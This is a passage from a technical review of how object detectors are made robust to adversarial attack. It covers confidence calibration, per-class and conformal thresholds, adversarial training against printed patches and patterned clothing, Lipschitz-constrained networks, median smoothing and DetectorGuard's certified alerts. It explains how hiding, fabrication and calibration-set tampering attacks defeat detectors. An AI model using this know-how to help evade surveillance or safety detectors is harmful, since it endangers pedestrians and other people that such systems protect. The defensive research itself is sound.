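*On Calibration of Object Detectors* (Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues, 2024) compared ways to correct a detector's confidence scores. Some methods add a term to the training loss. Others leave the detector unchanged and use a validation set to fit a function that makes its scores better calibrated. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve with two parameters, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. On the COCO benchmark, a transformer-based detector called Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 12.8 percentage points. The best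 training method reduced this to 8.7, isotonic regression to 1.3 and Platt scaling to 0.9. Fitting a function to the scores takes less computation than retraining and was far more effective here, which supports the case for tuning.

However, those figures cover only boxes that scored at least 0.30 before correction. Someone who needs a threshold of 0.1 would have to check the calibration of boxes with much lower scores, most of which are false. Correcting scores for one definition of calibration can also increase the error under the other. Platt scaling fitted to precision raised the error from 13.2 to 16.3 on the measure that includes IoU.

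Recalibration doesn't improve the detector's ability to separate objects from background. Both recalibration functions keep boxes of the same class in the same order, apart from ties, so a threshold on the corrected scores keeps exactly the boxes that some threshold on the original scores would have kept. Calibration helps the operator find the right point on the precision-recall curve, but it can't restore a point that an attack has removed by making the detector score false boxes above true ones.

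This view also depends on a sensible definition of a correct box. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) studies people who appear very small in infrared images from drones, and argues that IoU is an unsuitable test of correctness at that size. Rescaling the scores afterwards does not fix errors in the labels used to judge the boxes.

An operator without calibrated scores can run the usual search on a validation set, but pick the threshold with the lowest total cost instead of the highest F1. The weather study did this for every possible cost ratio with a single run of the detector over 21,831 driving images. It needed to store only 258 thresholds, each the best for some range of ratios. This method still requires the images encountered in use to resemble the labelled ones, so an attack can defeat it in the same way.

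### Thresholds for each class

Error costs and confidence scores both differ between classes. If missing a pedestrian is 19 times as costly as a spurious pedestrian detection, the rule gives a threshold of 0.05 for pedestrians. If the two errors are equally costly for traffic cones, the threshold is 0.5.

Oksuz and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each class, though not from costs. They minimised a measure called localisation-recall-precision error (LRP):

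LRP = (FP + FN + fit error) / (FP + FN + TP)

The fit error adds up how far each correct box falls short of a perfect match. On COCO, the error was lowest at a threshold of around 0.30 for the one-stage detector ATSS and around 0.70 for Faster R-CNN. At these thresholds, each detector reported about six boxes per image, while the average image held 7.3 objects.

When Oksuz and colleagues replaced Faster R-CNN's fixed threshold of 0.5 with a separate threshold for each class, LRP error fell modestly, from 76.2% to 74.8%, on images from a different collection.

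LRP also weights misses and spurious boxes equally, so these thresholds are too high for most safety uses. Kuzucu and colleagues report that Co-DETR, one of the most accurate detectors they tested, found 77.3% of objects with a precision of 89.9% at thresholds chosen this way. For every 1,000 objects, that is 227 misses and about 87 spurious boxes. If a miss is weighted nine times as heavily as a spurious box, misses account for 96% of the weighted total, which suggests that a lower threshold would be better.

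Class-wise tuning needs enough examples of each class, and rare classes may have only a few. Kuzucu and colleagues found that, after isotonic regression, 14 detectors had calibration errors of 6.7 to 8.9 percentage points on COCO, which has 80 classes. On LVIS, which has about 1,000 classes, many of them rare, three detectors had errors of around 17 points. The two sets of detectors differed, so the number of classes may explain only part of the gap.

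Setting a different threshold for each class gives an attacker another way to hide an object. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 for pedestrians and 0.5 for cones, and a pedestrian's box scores 0.4. If an attack changes the label to "cone" without changing the score, the box falls below the cone threshold and is discarded. With a single threshold of 0.05, the detector would have kept the box, though with the wrong label.

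### Choosing a threshold from a target miss rate

Some operators can't put a price on a miss but can say what share of objects they are prepared to miss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that turns such a target into a threshold. It requires n labelled images that were not used for training, called the calibration set. For each candidate threshold, the operator calculates the share of objects missed in each image and averages the shares. The chosen threshold is the highest one for which

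(n × average share missed + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the target. With α = 0.1 and 99 images, the average share missed must be no more than 0.091. With 999 images, it can be up to 0.099. With fewer than nine images, no threshold qualifies even if the detector misses nothing.

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next image the detector will be used on. The result for that image is unknown, so the method assumes that the detector misses every object in it. Suppose the operator could see all n + 1 images and chose the highest threshold at which the average share missed was at most α. The formula never gives a higher threshold than that, because the result it assumes for the last image is at least as bad as the real one. If the new image is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, its expected share missed is at most that average, and so at most α.

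The argument requires that lowering the threshold never increase the loss, which holds for a loss based on misses but not for one based on precision. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition the method can fail by almost any amount. The argument also requires the images to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 images is equally likely. Independent random draws from the same source are exchangeable.

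When both conditions hold, the method is accurate. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to a program that marks polyp pixels, with a target miss rate of 10%. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the program missed an average of 9.87% of polyp pixels. A test on COCO photographs gave 9.96%, but that task was to list the classes in each photograph, not to locate the objects.

*Conformal Risk Control for Pulmonary Nodule Detection* (2024) applies the method to a detector of lung nodules in three-dimensional scans. According to the weather study's review, with a target miss rate of 10%, the detector found 91.35% of the nodules that at least three radiologists had marked, with 2.25 false alarms per scan. On nodules that the radiologists agreed about less, the same target required 118 false alarms per scan. The method limits misses but doesn't limit the false alarms needed to meet the target.

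The guarantee also holds only on average. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) notes the same limitation in a closely related method, whose error rate can be above the target for some groups and below it for others. A detector that misses 10% of people on average could miss 5% of those nearby and 40% of those far away. Some targets can't be met at any threshold. In the weather study, the detector produced no usable box for 11% to 18% of objects even at a threshold of 0.001, which ruled out a target of 10%.

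### What happens in fog and at night

Changes in weather break exchangeability even without an attacker. If an operator calibrates on images from a mixture of conditions and then runs the detector in fog for an hour, the images from that hour are not a random draw from the mixture.

The weather study tested YOLOv8x with a target of missing at most 20% of objects. On DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in bad weather, a single threshold for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog and exceeded the target in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the share missed between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. On the driving dataset BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds met the target, but with 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

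Meeting a miss target may not be worth the added spurious boxes. Suppose a night image holds 20 objects, and a lower threshold cuts the share missed from 36% to 20% but adds 60 spurious boxes. The detector finds 3.2 more objects on average. If one miss counts as much as nine spurious boxes, finding those objects offsets only 29 of the added boxes, so the change does about twice as much harm as good. The study found that choosing a separate threshold for each weather condition gave between 0.98 and 1.03 times the total cost of a single threshold. These are interim results, and the main evaluation is still to come.

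Separate thresholds also require the system to identify the current condition. The researchers tried to recognise the weather from the camera image alone, but their estimators could not reliably identify fog. They also tried to predict a good threshold for each image, but every version failed the tests they had set in advance.

Other studies confirm that thresholds and calibration do not carry over well to new conditions. When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted isotonic regression on a different dataset from the one they tested on, D-ECE rose from 12.8 without the correction to 14.2 with it. For the driving test by Oksuz and colleagues described earlier, the weather study's review gives a miss rate of 58.1%, while 13.2% of the reported boxes were spurious. The detector therefore missed about nine objects for every spurious box, at thresholds meant to balance the two errors. *Generalization Under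 Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detectors used outside their training conditions, says that scores can become too high or too low, by amounts that vary with class and object size, and that correcting them is difficult without labelled images from the new conditions.

Even successful calibration of a detector's confidence scores does not make objects easier to find. On street scenes with synthetic fog, isotonic regression cut the calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but LRP stayed at about 69%, compared with 57% in clear weather, because the fog had made objects harder to find.

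In the weather study, scores were also too low in real fog. A separately trained model estimated the probability that each box was real. When a miss costs ten times as much as a spurious detection, the correct threshold is 9.1%, but 17% of the fog boxes with estimates near that value were real. An operator relying on those estimates would have dropped boxes just below the threshold that were worth keeping. A hiding attack causes the same kind of error deliberately, and usually on a larger scale.

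### Guarantees against a limited attack

An operator can photograph fog in advance and calibrate the threshold on the photographs. Attacks are harder to sample, because the attacker can choose one after the operator has set the threshold. Calibrating on images altered by one attack gives a guarantee only for images altered in the same way.

Some extensions of conformal risk control allow the calibration images to differ from the new ones. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives more weight to calibration images thought to resemble the new image. The bound on the miss rate loosens as the two sets become less alike, by an amount the operator usually does not know. If the attacked images are nothing like the clean ones, the bound is so loose that the detector could miss every object and still satisfy it.

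Other methods address attacks directly by assuming a limit on how much the attacker can change the image. Most of this work concerns conformal prediction, the older method from which conformal risk control developed. Conformal prediction returns a set of possible labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that changes too small to see can sharply reduce how often the set contains the right label. Robust versions calculate the worst effect any change within the limit could have on the scores, then choose a threshold that would still work in that case.

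*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) extends this approach to conformal risk control, and so in principle to miss rates. The method adds random noise to both the calibration images and the new image. An attacker's small change to the image can then change the output, averaged over the noise, only by a limited amount, so the worst loss can be bounded. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) looks for ways to calculate such bounds with less computation.

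A threshold set low enough to withstand an attack also produces more spurious boxes on clean images. In the ten-object image, at a threshold of 0.22, the detector finds nine objects and reports four spurious boxes. To keep those nine under any attack that can halve their scores, the operator must lower the threshold to 0.11, and the detector then reports six spurious boxes whether or not there is an attack. The stronger the attack the operator wants to withstand, the lower the threshold must be.

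The type of limit also matters. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a 2021 method by Gendler and colleagues that limits the total size of the change across the image. This suits attacks that make small changes to every pixel, but not adversarial patches, which make large changes.

An attacker might also tamper with the calibration set. Deleting the labels of the objects that are hardest to detect would lower the measured miss rate, so the method would choose a higher threshold and miss more real objects. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* offers guarantees against limited tampering of this kind, again for conformal prediction.

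Researchers developed these robust methods mainly for classifiers, and apparently no one has tried any of them on an object detector. Non-maximum suppression would make them harder to apply to detection, because a small change to two scores can reverse which of two overlapping boxes survives. Bounding each score separately would not be enough to show that the detector still reports the object.

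## The view that the detector should be retrained or its scores made stable

Changing the threshold only selects a different point on the detector's existing precision-recall curve. In the ten-object image, after an attack halved the scores of the true boxes, no threshold gave a precision above 0.67. Those who favor changing the detector argue that only a different network can restore the part of the curve that an attack removes.

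A test in *Can't Slow me Down* supports this argument. The researchers tested a small YOLOv5 model under three kinds of attack that add many false boxes, and varied the NMS threshold from 0.3 to 0.9. Without a defence, mean average precision (mAP) was between 3.7% and 13.0% at every setting. Since mAP covers the whole range of confidence thresholds, tuning the NMS or confidence threshold would have achieved little. After the researchers retrained the model with their method, Underload, mAP under the same three kinds of attack was between 36.9% and 61.9%.

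Developers can change the network in two main ways. They can train it on attacked images until it handles them correctly, or build it so that a small change to the image can change its scores only slightly.

### How adversarial training works

Adversarial training adds a step to ordinary training. Before each update of the weights, the program searches for a change to the image that makes the loss as large as possible. Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026), in *LipSSD*, write the whole procedure as one problem:

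min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(D(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training image, y its correct labels, D the detector, θ its weights, and δ a change to the image no larger than a set limit.

As in TOG, the inner search moves every pixel in small steps, here in the direction that raises the loss on the correct labels. After a few steps, the program holds the altered image fixed and updates the weights to lower its loss for the same labels. The search then starts again on the next images, using the updated network. With four search steps, each weight update takes about five passes through the network instead of one.

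A change to an image can raise a detector's classification loss while lowering its localisation loss, or the reverse. Suppose brightening a pixel raises the classification loss by 0.2 but lowers the localisation loss by 0.3. A search for the highest total loss would darken the pixel and lose the increase in classification loss. In an early method of adversarial training for detectors, published in 2019, Zhang and Wang therefore ran a separate search on each loss and trained on whichever altered image had the higher total loss.

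Their method also made detectors worse on clean images. Xiang and Mittal put the loss of average precision (AP) on PASCAL VOC at about 26%. Later tests suggest that the loss depends heavily on the detector and the training set-up. In *Can't Slow me Down*, the loss was 17%, 21% and 31% on three YOLO models. When Lébé and colleagues trained the SSD detector following the original design, its mean AP on clean images fell from 78.7% to 46.6%. When they left out batch normalisation, a common step that rescales values inside the network, it fell only to 64.1%.

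The version without batch normalisation reached an mAP of 33.1% under TOG's hiding attack, compared with 0.9% for the undefended detector. It gained 32 points on attacked images but lost 15 on clean ones, so its average over all images improves only if more than about 31% of them are attacked. This threshold assumes that every point of mAP is equally valuable. An operator who expects attacks to be rare but very harmful could reasonably accept the loss on clean images at a much lower attack rate.

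### Training against patches and printed clothing

Zhang and Wang trained with faint changes to the whole image, which an attacker standing in front of a camera cannot easily make. In *PBCAT* (2025), Li, Zhu and colleagues trained detectors to resist patches and clothing printed with adversarial patterns, which covers far more of a person than a patch.

During PBCAT training, each object has a 50% chance of receiving a patch. The program places the patch at a random position near the centre of the object, because a fixed position could reveal where the box should go. It divides the patch into 64 squares and keeps the 32 where changes affect the loss most. It then adds noise to the whole image, which can change pixels by up to 64 of 255 brightness levels in the patch and up to 4 elsewhere. A single backward pass supplies the gradients for both the image and the weights, which keeps the amount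 of computation close to that of ordinary training.

The table gives AP (%) for finding people with Faster R-CNN. Li and colleagues built the attacks separately against each defended detector.

| Test | No defence | Zhang and Wang's training | PBCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs | 96.2 | 92.3 | 95.4 |
| Printed patch | 37.3 | 54.6 | 77.6 |
| Clean synthetic scenes | 86.4 | 89.4 | 92.5 |
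| Patterned clothing (AdvTexture) | 0.2 | 1.4 | 60.2 |
| Camouflage clothing (AdvCaT) | 0.3 | 34.5 | 56.4 |

None of the ten tested defences that do not use adversarial training kept AP above 6% against AdvTexture or AdvCaT clothing. Most of these defences filter the image or the network's internal features. AdvOD, a newer form of adversarial training that also uses only faint changes to the whole image, reached an AP of 30.5% against AdvTexture and 39.6% against AdvCaT.

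A detector trained on patches alone had an AP of 35.4% against the printed patch, slightly worse than no defence. Adding the faint noise raised this to 72.8%. Doubling the width and height of the training patches cut AP against AdvTexture clothing from 50.8% to 24.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that a large patch destroys too much of the object for the network to learn from it.

PBCAT's results were less even on other detectors. DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, reached 56.8% against the camouflage clothing but 16.8% against AdvTexture. FCOS, a one-stage detector, did better against AdvTexture (55.1%) than against the clothing (26.0%). Success against one printed pattern is therefore weak evidence of success against another.

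Yerushalmi Levi, Grolman and colleagues, in *KDAT* (2025), try to avoid the loss of performance on clean images altogether. They make two copies of a trained detector. One copy, the teacher, stays fixed and processes clean images. The other, the student, processes both the clean images and patched versions, and training penalises it for differing from the teacher as well as for wrong detections. To compare the two copies' internal features on a patched image, the method gives the teacher the same image with the patch blacked out. The student therefore learns to ignore the patch without having to infer what is behind it.

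With only 200 clean training images, KDAT raised Faster R-CNN's clean mAP on COCO from 48.3% to 50.6%, and its mAP on patched images from 22.9% to 34.4%. Ordinary adversarial training cut clean mAP to 35.1%. On a dataset of physically attacked shop products, KDAT raised mAP on attacked images from 56.8% to 78.8% and lowered clean mAP by about one point, but the test set had only 30 attacked images.

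The COCO test probably inflates the gains because it includes only images on which the patch had already fooled the undefended detector, which partly explains that detector's low score. When Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues built new patches against the retrained detectors, a successful attack took on average only 8% to 10% more search steps than before. KDAT seems useful against patches already made for the original detector, but it adds little work for an attacker who adapts to it. PBCAT's results are better evidence that retraining can protect against such an attacker.

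### Training against floods of false boxes

Underload targets spurious boxes by making the inner search raise only the objectness part of the loss. The researchers found that attacks needed smaller changes to create false boxes on the background than on real objects, so they mask out much of each object during the search to concentrate training on the background.

On PASCAL VOC, Underload lowered the YOLOv5 model's clean mAP by 4.4 points, compared with 15.6 points for Zhang and Wang's method. Under the Phantom Sponges attack, Underload raised mAP from 7.5% to 61.3%, and the older method raised it to 54.7%. Under the Daedalus attack, the two methods were almost equal, at 50.3% and 50.1%. Underload had almost no advantage on clean images of driving scenes, which have small objects and large areas of background. Clean mAP fell from 50.7% to 34.6% with Underload and to 34.0% with the older method.

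Speed gives more direct evidence that Underload reduces the number of spurious boxes. NMS takes longer when it receives many candidates, and under attack the researchers' small onboard computer processed only 13 frames per second. With Underload it processed 43, which means that NMS must have received far fewer false candidates. The speed does not show whether the detector also became less likely to report real objects.

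One sentence in the paper's appendix states that a higher NMS threshold keeps fewer boxes. This is backwards, as the paper's own algorithm confirms.

### What average precision leaves unknown

All of these studies give their main results as AP or mAP, which do not separate missed objects from spurious boxes. Suppose 100 people wear adversarial clothing and two detectors each have an AP of 60%. The first might find 60 people and report no spurious boxes. The second might find all 100 but also report about 67 spurious boxes, mixed in at every score so that precision is 0.6 throughout. If a miss is given a weight of 9 and a spurious box a weight of 1, the first detector's errors total 360 and the second's total 67.

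*ARMOR* avoids part of this problem by also reporting the average confidence on real cars. One of its detectors was fine-tuned in the ordinary way on 780 aerial images with simulated weather. Under a patch built against that detector, AP stayed at 0.95, but the average confidence on cars fell to 0.14. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the detector would miss nearly all the cars.

This case also weakens the general argument for retraining. The attack left most true boxes ranked above the false ones, so a lower threshold would have recovered most of the cars. But the operator would have needed either to know that the threshold had to change, or to have chosen one in advance that was low enough for the attack and also worked on clean images.

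ARMOR's own training can trade one error for the other, as a threshold does. It puts patches of random pixels on the cars, with no adversarial search, and blacks out everything outside their boxes. When the researchers stopped at this stage, average confidence under attack was 0.59, but AP was only 0.30 because the detector reported many false boxes. A last stage that mixed the original images back in raised AP to 0.97 and confidence to 0.62. By AP alone, this detector is barely better than the fine-tuned one (0.97 against 0.95), but it would find far more cars at a threshold of 0.5. The test used only 63 images from one fixed camera, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

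### How stable scores protect both sides of the threshold

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better search might find an attack that the training missed. A limit on how fast the scores can change would give one. Suppose that a change of size r to the image can move any score by at most L × r. The constant L is called a Lipschitz constant. For a confidence threshold t and a box with score s:

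- if s − t > L × r, the attack cannot push the box below the threshold
- if t − s > L × r, the attack cannot push the box above it

Raising the threshold shrinks the first margin and widens the second by the same amount. With L = 0.1 and r = 2, an attack can move each score by up to 0.2. At a threshold of 0.5, a detected box is safe from hiding only if it scores above 0.7, and an undetected box is certain not to appear only if it scores below 0.3. The table applies this to the ten-object image, which has nine true boxes and six false ones.

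| Confidence threshold | True boxes that cannot be hidden | False boxes that cannot appear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 5 |

The main attraction of stable scores is that a smaller L improves both columns at once, which moving the threshold cannot do. If L falls to 0.04 and the scores stay the same, an attack can move each score by only 0.08. At a threshold of 0.5, six true boxes then cannot be hidden and four false boxes cannot appear.

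However, constraining L may also change the scores. A network that gives every box a score of 0.5 has an L of zero but is useless. The margins depend on the distance between true and false scores relative to L, so a constraint that halves both does not improve the margins in practice.

A low threshold leaves little margin for background boxes. The cost rule in the previous section gives a threshold of 0.1 when a miss counts nine times as much as a spurious box. If an attack can move scores by 0.2, even a background box that scores zero might pass. The detector has thousands of such candidates, and the margin argument doesn't guarantee that any of them will stay below the threshold.

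Stable scores also don't guarantee a correct detection, because NMS compares boxes with each other. Suppose a true box scores 0.75 and a badly placed box that overlaps it scores 0.6. The true box would stay above a score threshold of 0.5 even if an attack lowered its score by 0.2. But an attack could lower it to 0.65 and raise the other to 0.7, and NMS would then delete the true box. To rule this out, the scores must differ by more than 2 × L × r, or the overlap must stay below the NMS threshold under every permitted attack.

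The box's position needs its own limit too, because a badly placed box counts as both a missed and a spurious detection even if its confidence has not changed. Moving a 100-by-100-pixel box sideways by 34 pixels is enough to lower its IoU with the object to just below 0.5.

### Building the limit into the network

A network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. Ten layers that can each double a change in their input could together multiply it by 1,024, but ten layers with a constant of 1 cannot enlarge it. To apply this idea to SSD, Lébé and colleagues built LipSSD, in which they constrain the convolutional layers that extract features and the part that predicts classes, and replace most of the other operations with versions that do not enlarge changes. They do not constrain the part that predicts box positions or alter the confidence threshold and NMS.

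The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. The table gives mAP (%) under the three TOG attacks, for changes of size 3 on PASCAL VOC and size 1 on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. SLipSSD is a variant with a looser constraint.

| Dataset and detector | Clean | Hiding | Fabrication | Mislabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, SSD | 78.7 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
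| VOC, SLipSSD | 65.1 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 40.0 |
| VOC, LipSSD | 56.6 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 52.0 |
| KITTI, SSD | 79.8 | 32.7 | 21.1 | 34.8 |
| KITTI, LipSSD | 76.8 | 75.9 | 74.0 | 76.4 |

LipSSD did much better than SSD under all three attacks, without training on any attacked images. On VOC it lost 22 points of clean mAP, a larger drop than adversarial training without batch normalisation caused. One likely reason is that its constraints prevent it from starting with weights pretrained on large image collections. On KITTI, which has three classes instead of 20, it lost only three points.

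Developers can choose how much clean accuracy to give up by changing one number in the training loss. They can also combine the constraint with adversarial training. At attack size 5 on VOC, SLipSSD with Zhang and Wang's training had an mAP of 36.2% under fabrication and 53.7% under mislabelling, compared with 32.6% and 38.4% for SSD with the same training. SLipSSD did slightly worse than SSD against the two attacks used in training, so the constraint seems to help most with attacks that the training did not include.

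These attacks are small. A change of size 3, spread evenly over a 300 by 300 colour image, alters each value by about 1.5 of 255 brightness levels. TOG's original limit of 0.031 per value allows a change of size up to 16 on the same image. Turning a 50 by 50 pixel patch from black to white is a change of size 87. LipSSD's results therefore give little information about patches. Guarantees against patches rely on different methods, which the next two sections cover.

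LipSSD also provides no guarantee, even against small changes. Lébé and colleagues measured how the detector performed under particular attacks but did not calculate margins for individual boxes, citing NMS, IoU matching and box-position prediction as the obstacles. Their method roughly doubles training time but does not slow the finished detector. They did not apply it to transformer-based detectors because nobody has found a good way to constrain the attention layers these detectors depend on.

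### Taking the median over noisy copies

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, obtain a guarantee without changing the network. Their program adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs the complete detector on each copy, and reports the median position of each box edge. The median is more reliable than the mean. If 99 copies put the left edge at pixel 100 and one puts it at pixel 640, the mean is 105.4 but the median is still 100.

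The guarantee follows from how little an attack can change the set of noisy copies. When the attack is small compared with the noise, most noisy versions of the attacked image could also have come from the clean one. If the attack has size at most ε and the noise has standard deviation σ, the median on the attacked image must lie between two percentiles of the results on the clean image:

lower percentile = Φ(−ε / σ)

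upper percentile = Φ(ε / σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, the percentiles are about 7.5% and 92.5%. If 85% of the noisy copies put the left edge between pixels 96 and 108, and the rest fall equally on either side, no attack within the limit can move the median outside that range. Chiang and colleagues calculate such a range for each of the four edges, then find the box within those ranges that fits the real object worst. If that box has a high enough IoU, they certify the position. They treat the class label as a fifth value and certify it only if the lower and upper limits are the same class.

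The method runs the whole detector on each copy, so it covers NMS without analysing it separately. Boxes are hard to match between copies because each copy may give a different number of them in a different order. The program groups boxes by class or by region of the image, sorts each group, and fills empty places with infinity. With the numbers above, a box absent from more than 7.5% of the copies has an upper limit of infinity, so the method cannot guarantee that it will survive an attack. By the same reasoning, a place empty in more than 92.5% of the copies must stay empty, which limits how many boxes an attack can add.

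The confidence threshold still matters, because the detector applies it to every noisy copy. A higher threshold makes faint objects disappear from more copies, so fewer of these objects have a guarantee against being hidden. It also leaves more places without boxes, which strengthens the guarantee against added boxes.

The guarantee covers only tiny changes and takes a lot of computation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one colour value of one pixel from black to full brightness is a change of size 1, nearly three times the limit of 0.36. Lébé and colleagues note that the original work ran the detector 2,000 times for each result. At 10 milliseconds per run, one image would take 20 seconds, far too slow for a moving car.

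## The view that a defence should raise an alert when an object may be hidden

Median smoothing guarantees a detection only against changes far smaller than a patch. A system can offer a weaker guarantee against patches, that it will either find the object or raise an alert so that a person can take over. This gives the operator a new kind of error to manage, false alerts on images that nobody has attacked.

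*CrossCert* (2024), which concerns image classifiers, formally defines the two guarantees. "Certified recovery" means that no attack within the stated limit can change the prediction. "Certified detection" means that any attack that changes the prediction must trigger a warning. "Detection" here means noticing an attack, not finding objects.

DetectorGuard, by Xiang and Mittal, provides the second kind of guarantee for individual objects. They present it as the first defence that makes object detectors provably robust to patches that hide objects.

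### Pairing an accurate detector with a robust map

When Xiang and Mittal began their work, researchers had already built image classifiers with provable resistance to patches. These classifiers give one label per image, while a detector must find many objects. Even the best classifier lost more than 20% of its accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, and a detector built directly from it would make too many mistakes to be useful.

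DetectorGuard runs two systems on each image. The base detector is an ordinary one such as YOLOv4, which is accurate but easy to fool. The other system uses a robust classifier to produce an objectness map, a coarse grid of ones and zeros that marks where objects seem to be. The map is less accurate than the base detector but harder to manipulate.

As a final step, DetectorGuard checks whether the base detector has drawn a box on every large active region of the map. If so, it outputs the base detector's boxes unchanged. If not, it outputs only an alert. To hide an object without causing an alert, an attacker has to make the base detector miss it and erase it from the map.

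### How the map limits a patch's influence

A network's receptive field is the area of the image that affects one of its features. In ResNet-50, a common classifier, this area is 483 by 483 pixels, wider than the 416-pixel images that DetectorGuard uses. A small patch can therefore disturb a large share of the features. DetectorGuard instead uses BagNet-33, a modified ResNet-50 in which each feature depends on only 33 by 33 pixels.

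For a patch p pixels wide, a receptive field of r pixels and a spacing of s pixels between neighbouring features, the number of features the patch can affect along each axis is at most

(p + r − 1) / s, rounded up

A 32-pixel patch can affect at most 8 features in each direction when the receptive field is 33 pixels and the spacing is 8 pixels. That is at most 64 of the 2,304 features in the 48-by-48 grid, or less than 3%.

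Small receptive fields make a classifier less accurate because it can't use the wider scene. *PatchGuard* (2020), an earlier defence for classifiers, reports accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. ResNet-50 reached 97.0%, BagNet-33 91.3%, and BagNet-9, whose features cover only 9 by 9 pixels, 76.4%.

A defence has to limit the influence of each corrupted feature as well as the number of corrupted features. The classifier combines every feature's scores for each class, so a single corrupted feature with a score of −10,000 for "person" could cancel the evidence from all the others. DetectorGuard prevents this by clipping negative scores to zero. An attacker can then remove a corrupted feature's support for a class but can't make it count against the class. In *PatchGuard*'s tests, clipping at zero lowered BagNet-33's accuracy by only half a percentage point, to 90.8%.

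The program then slides a window of 8 by 8 features across the grid. At each position, it combines the clipped scores into one score for each class and one for background, and adds these scores to a running total at every point in the window. Each point away from the edges lies in 64 windows, so its total includes the scores from all 64.

At each point, the program keeps the highest total for any class except background and discards the class name, so a motorbike misclassified as a bicycle still counts as an object. Finally, the program binarises the map by marking a point as active if its total exceeds T times the window area, where T is the binarisation threshold.

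### From the map to an alert

The program next compares the base detector's boxes with the map. If a box contains any active points, both systems have detected something there, so the program treats those points as explained and sets them to zero.

If a box contains no active points, the program keeps it, on the assumption that the map has missed a real object. Xiang and Mittal call this a benign mismatch.

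Active points that lie outside every box may belong to a hidden object. Some are only noise, so DetectorGuard runs the clustering algorithm DBSCAN on them and ignores isolated points. It raises an alert if any cluster remains. With the default settings, a cluster needs a point with at least 24 active points within 3 grid steps. A circle of that radius holds 29 grid points, so a cluster must contain a nearly full disc of active points.

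Under these rules, when the map misses an object in a clean image, the output does not change, because the base detector's box stands. But marking empty background can cause a false alert and remove every box in the image. Xiang and Mittal therefore tuned the map to mark little background, even though it then misses many objects.

### Why an attacker cannot silently hide a certified object

Certification starts with a clean image in which people have marked the objects. The base detector must find the object on this image, without a false alert. The certifying program then takes each possible patch position in turn and works out the lowest map an attacker could cause:

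1. Features whose receptive fields do not touch the patch keep their clean scores.
2. Clipping keeps every corrupted score at or above zero, so setting them all to zero gives a lower limit for each window.
3. Adding window scores, taking the highest class total and applying the threshold all preserve this limit. Any point still active in this worst case is active under every attack from that position.
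4. If these points form a cluster inside the object's box, the cluster survives every such attack, because extra active points cannot break it up.

If an attacker uses that position and no reported box overlaps the object, the cluster has no matching box, so DetectorGuard raises an alert. If a box does overlap the object, DetectorGuard has detected at least part of it. The program certifies the object only if a cluster remains for every permitted patch position. A 32-by-32 patch has about 148,000 possible positions on a 416-by-416 image, which correspond to about 1,600 on the feature grid.

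The proof makes no assumption about the content of the patch, so it holds against an attacker who knows the networks and every threshold.

DetectorGuard's guarantee uses a weaker definition of "detected" than the usual scoring rule does. A box over one corner of a certified pedestrian, labelled "dog", is enough to satisfy the guarantee. Xiang and Mittal defend this definition by noting that a patch may cover much of the object, and that a car can stop for a partly detected pedestrian. They add that a car can also stop if it mistakes another car for a pedestrian.

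DetectorGuard is weaker in crowds because its matching step does not check which object a box belongs to. If one person stands partly behind another, the step can match the box on the person in front to some of the active points on the person behind. If the remaining points do not form a large enough cluster, DetectorGuard raises no alert, even though the base detector has missed the person behind.

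### Working the binarisation threshold

With 8-by-8 windows and T = 32, the cut-off is 32 × 64 = 2,048. Suppose a point on an object lies in 64 windows that each contribute 40. Its total is 2,560, so it is active. If a patch reduces the contribution of 16 of these windows to zero, the total falls to 48 × 40 = 1,920, and the point is no longer active in the map.

At T = 28, the cut-off is 1,792 and the point remains active. But a background point that receives 30 from each of its 64 windows also scores 1,920, so it is now active too, even on clean images. A group of such points can cause a false alert. No value of T separates the attacked object from this background, because their totals are the same.

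Silencing whole windows is a simplification, because a real patch weakens many windows partially, by an amount that depends on how far the patch is from the point. The next table assumes that every feature contributes equally to its windows and that the patch affects a block of 8 by 8 features, level with the point.

| Position of the affected features | Total left at the point | Active at T = 32? | Active at T = 28? |
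|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on the point | 1,120 | No | No |
| Directly beside it | 1,720 | No | No |
| One feature between them | 1,930 | No | Yes |
| Two features between them | 2,110 | Yes | Yes |
| Seven or more between them | 2,560 | Yes | Yes |

Lowering T from 32 to 28 recovers the point at only one of these distances. T would have to fall below 17.5, and the cut-off below 1,120, to recover a point at the centre of a patch, and that would let in far more background.

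Enough of an object's points must survive the attack to form a cluster. If all 29 points in a circle are active before the attack, losing six leaves 23, one too few for a cluster. Points near the cut-off can therefore affect whether the program certifies the object.

Xiang and Mittal found the same trade-off when they varied T on the PASCAL VOC photographs. At lower values, the defence certified more objects but raised more false alerts, and AP fell. They set T to 32 for VOC, 36 for COCO and 11 for KITTI. This range suggests that an operator would have to tune T again for a new kind of image.

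The other settings have similar effects. A larger window gives the classifier more context and reduces false alerts, but it also lets a patch affect more windows. Stricter clustering rules reduce both false alerts and the number of certified objects.

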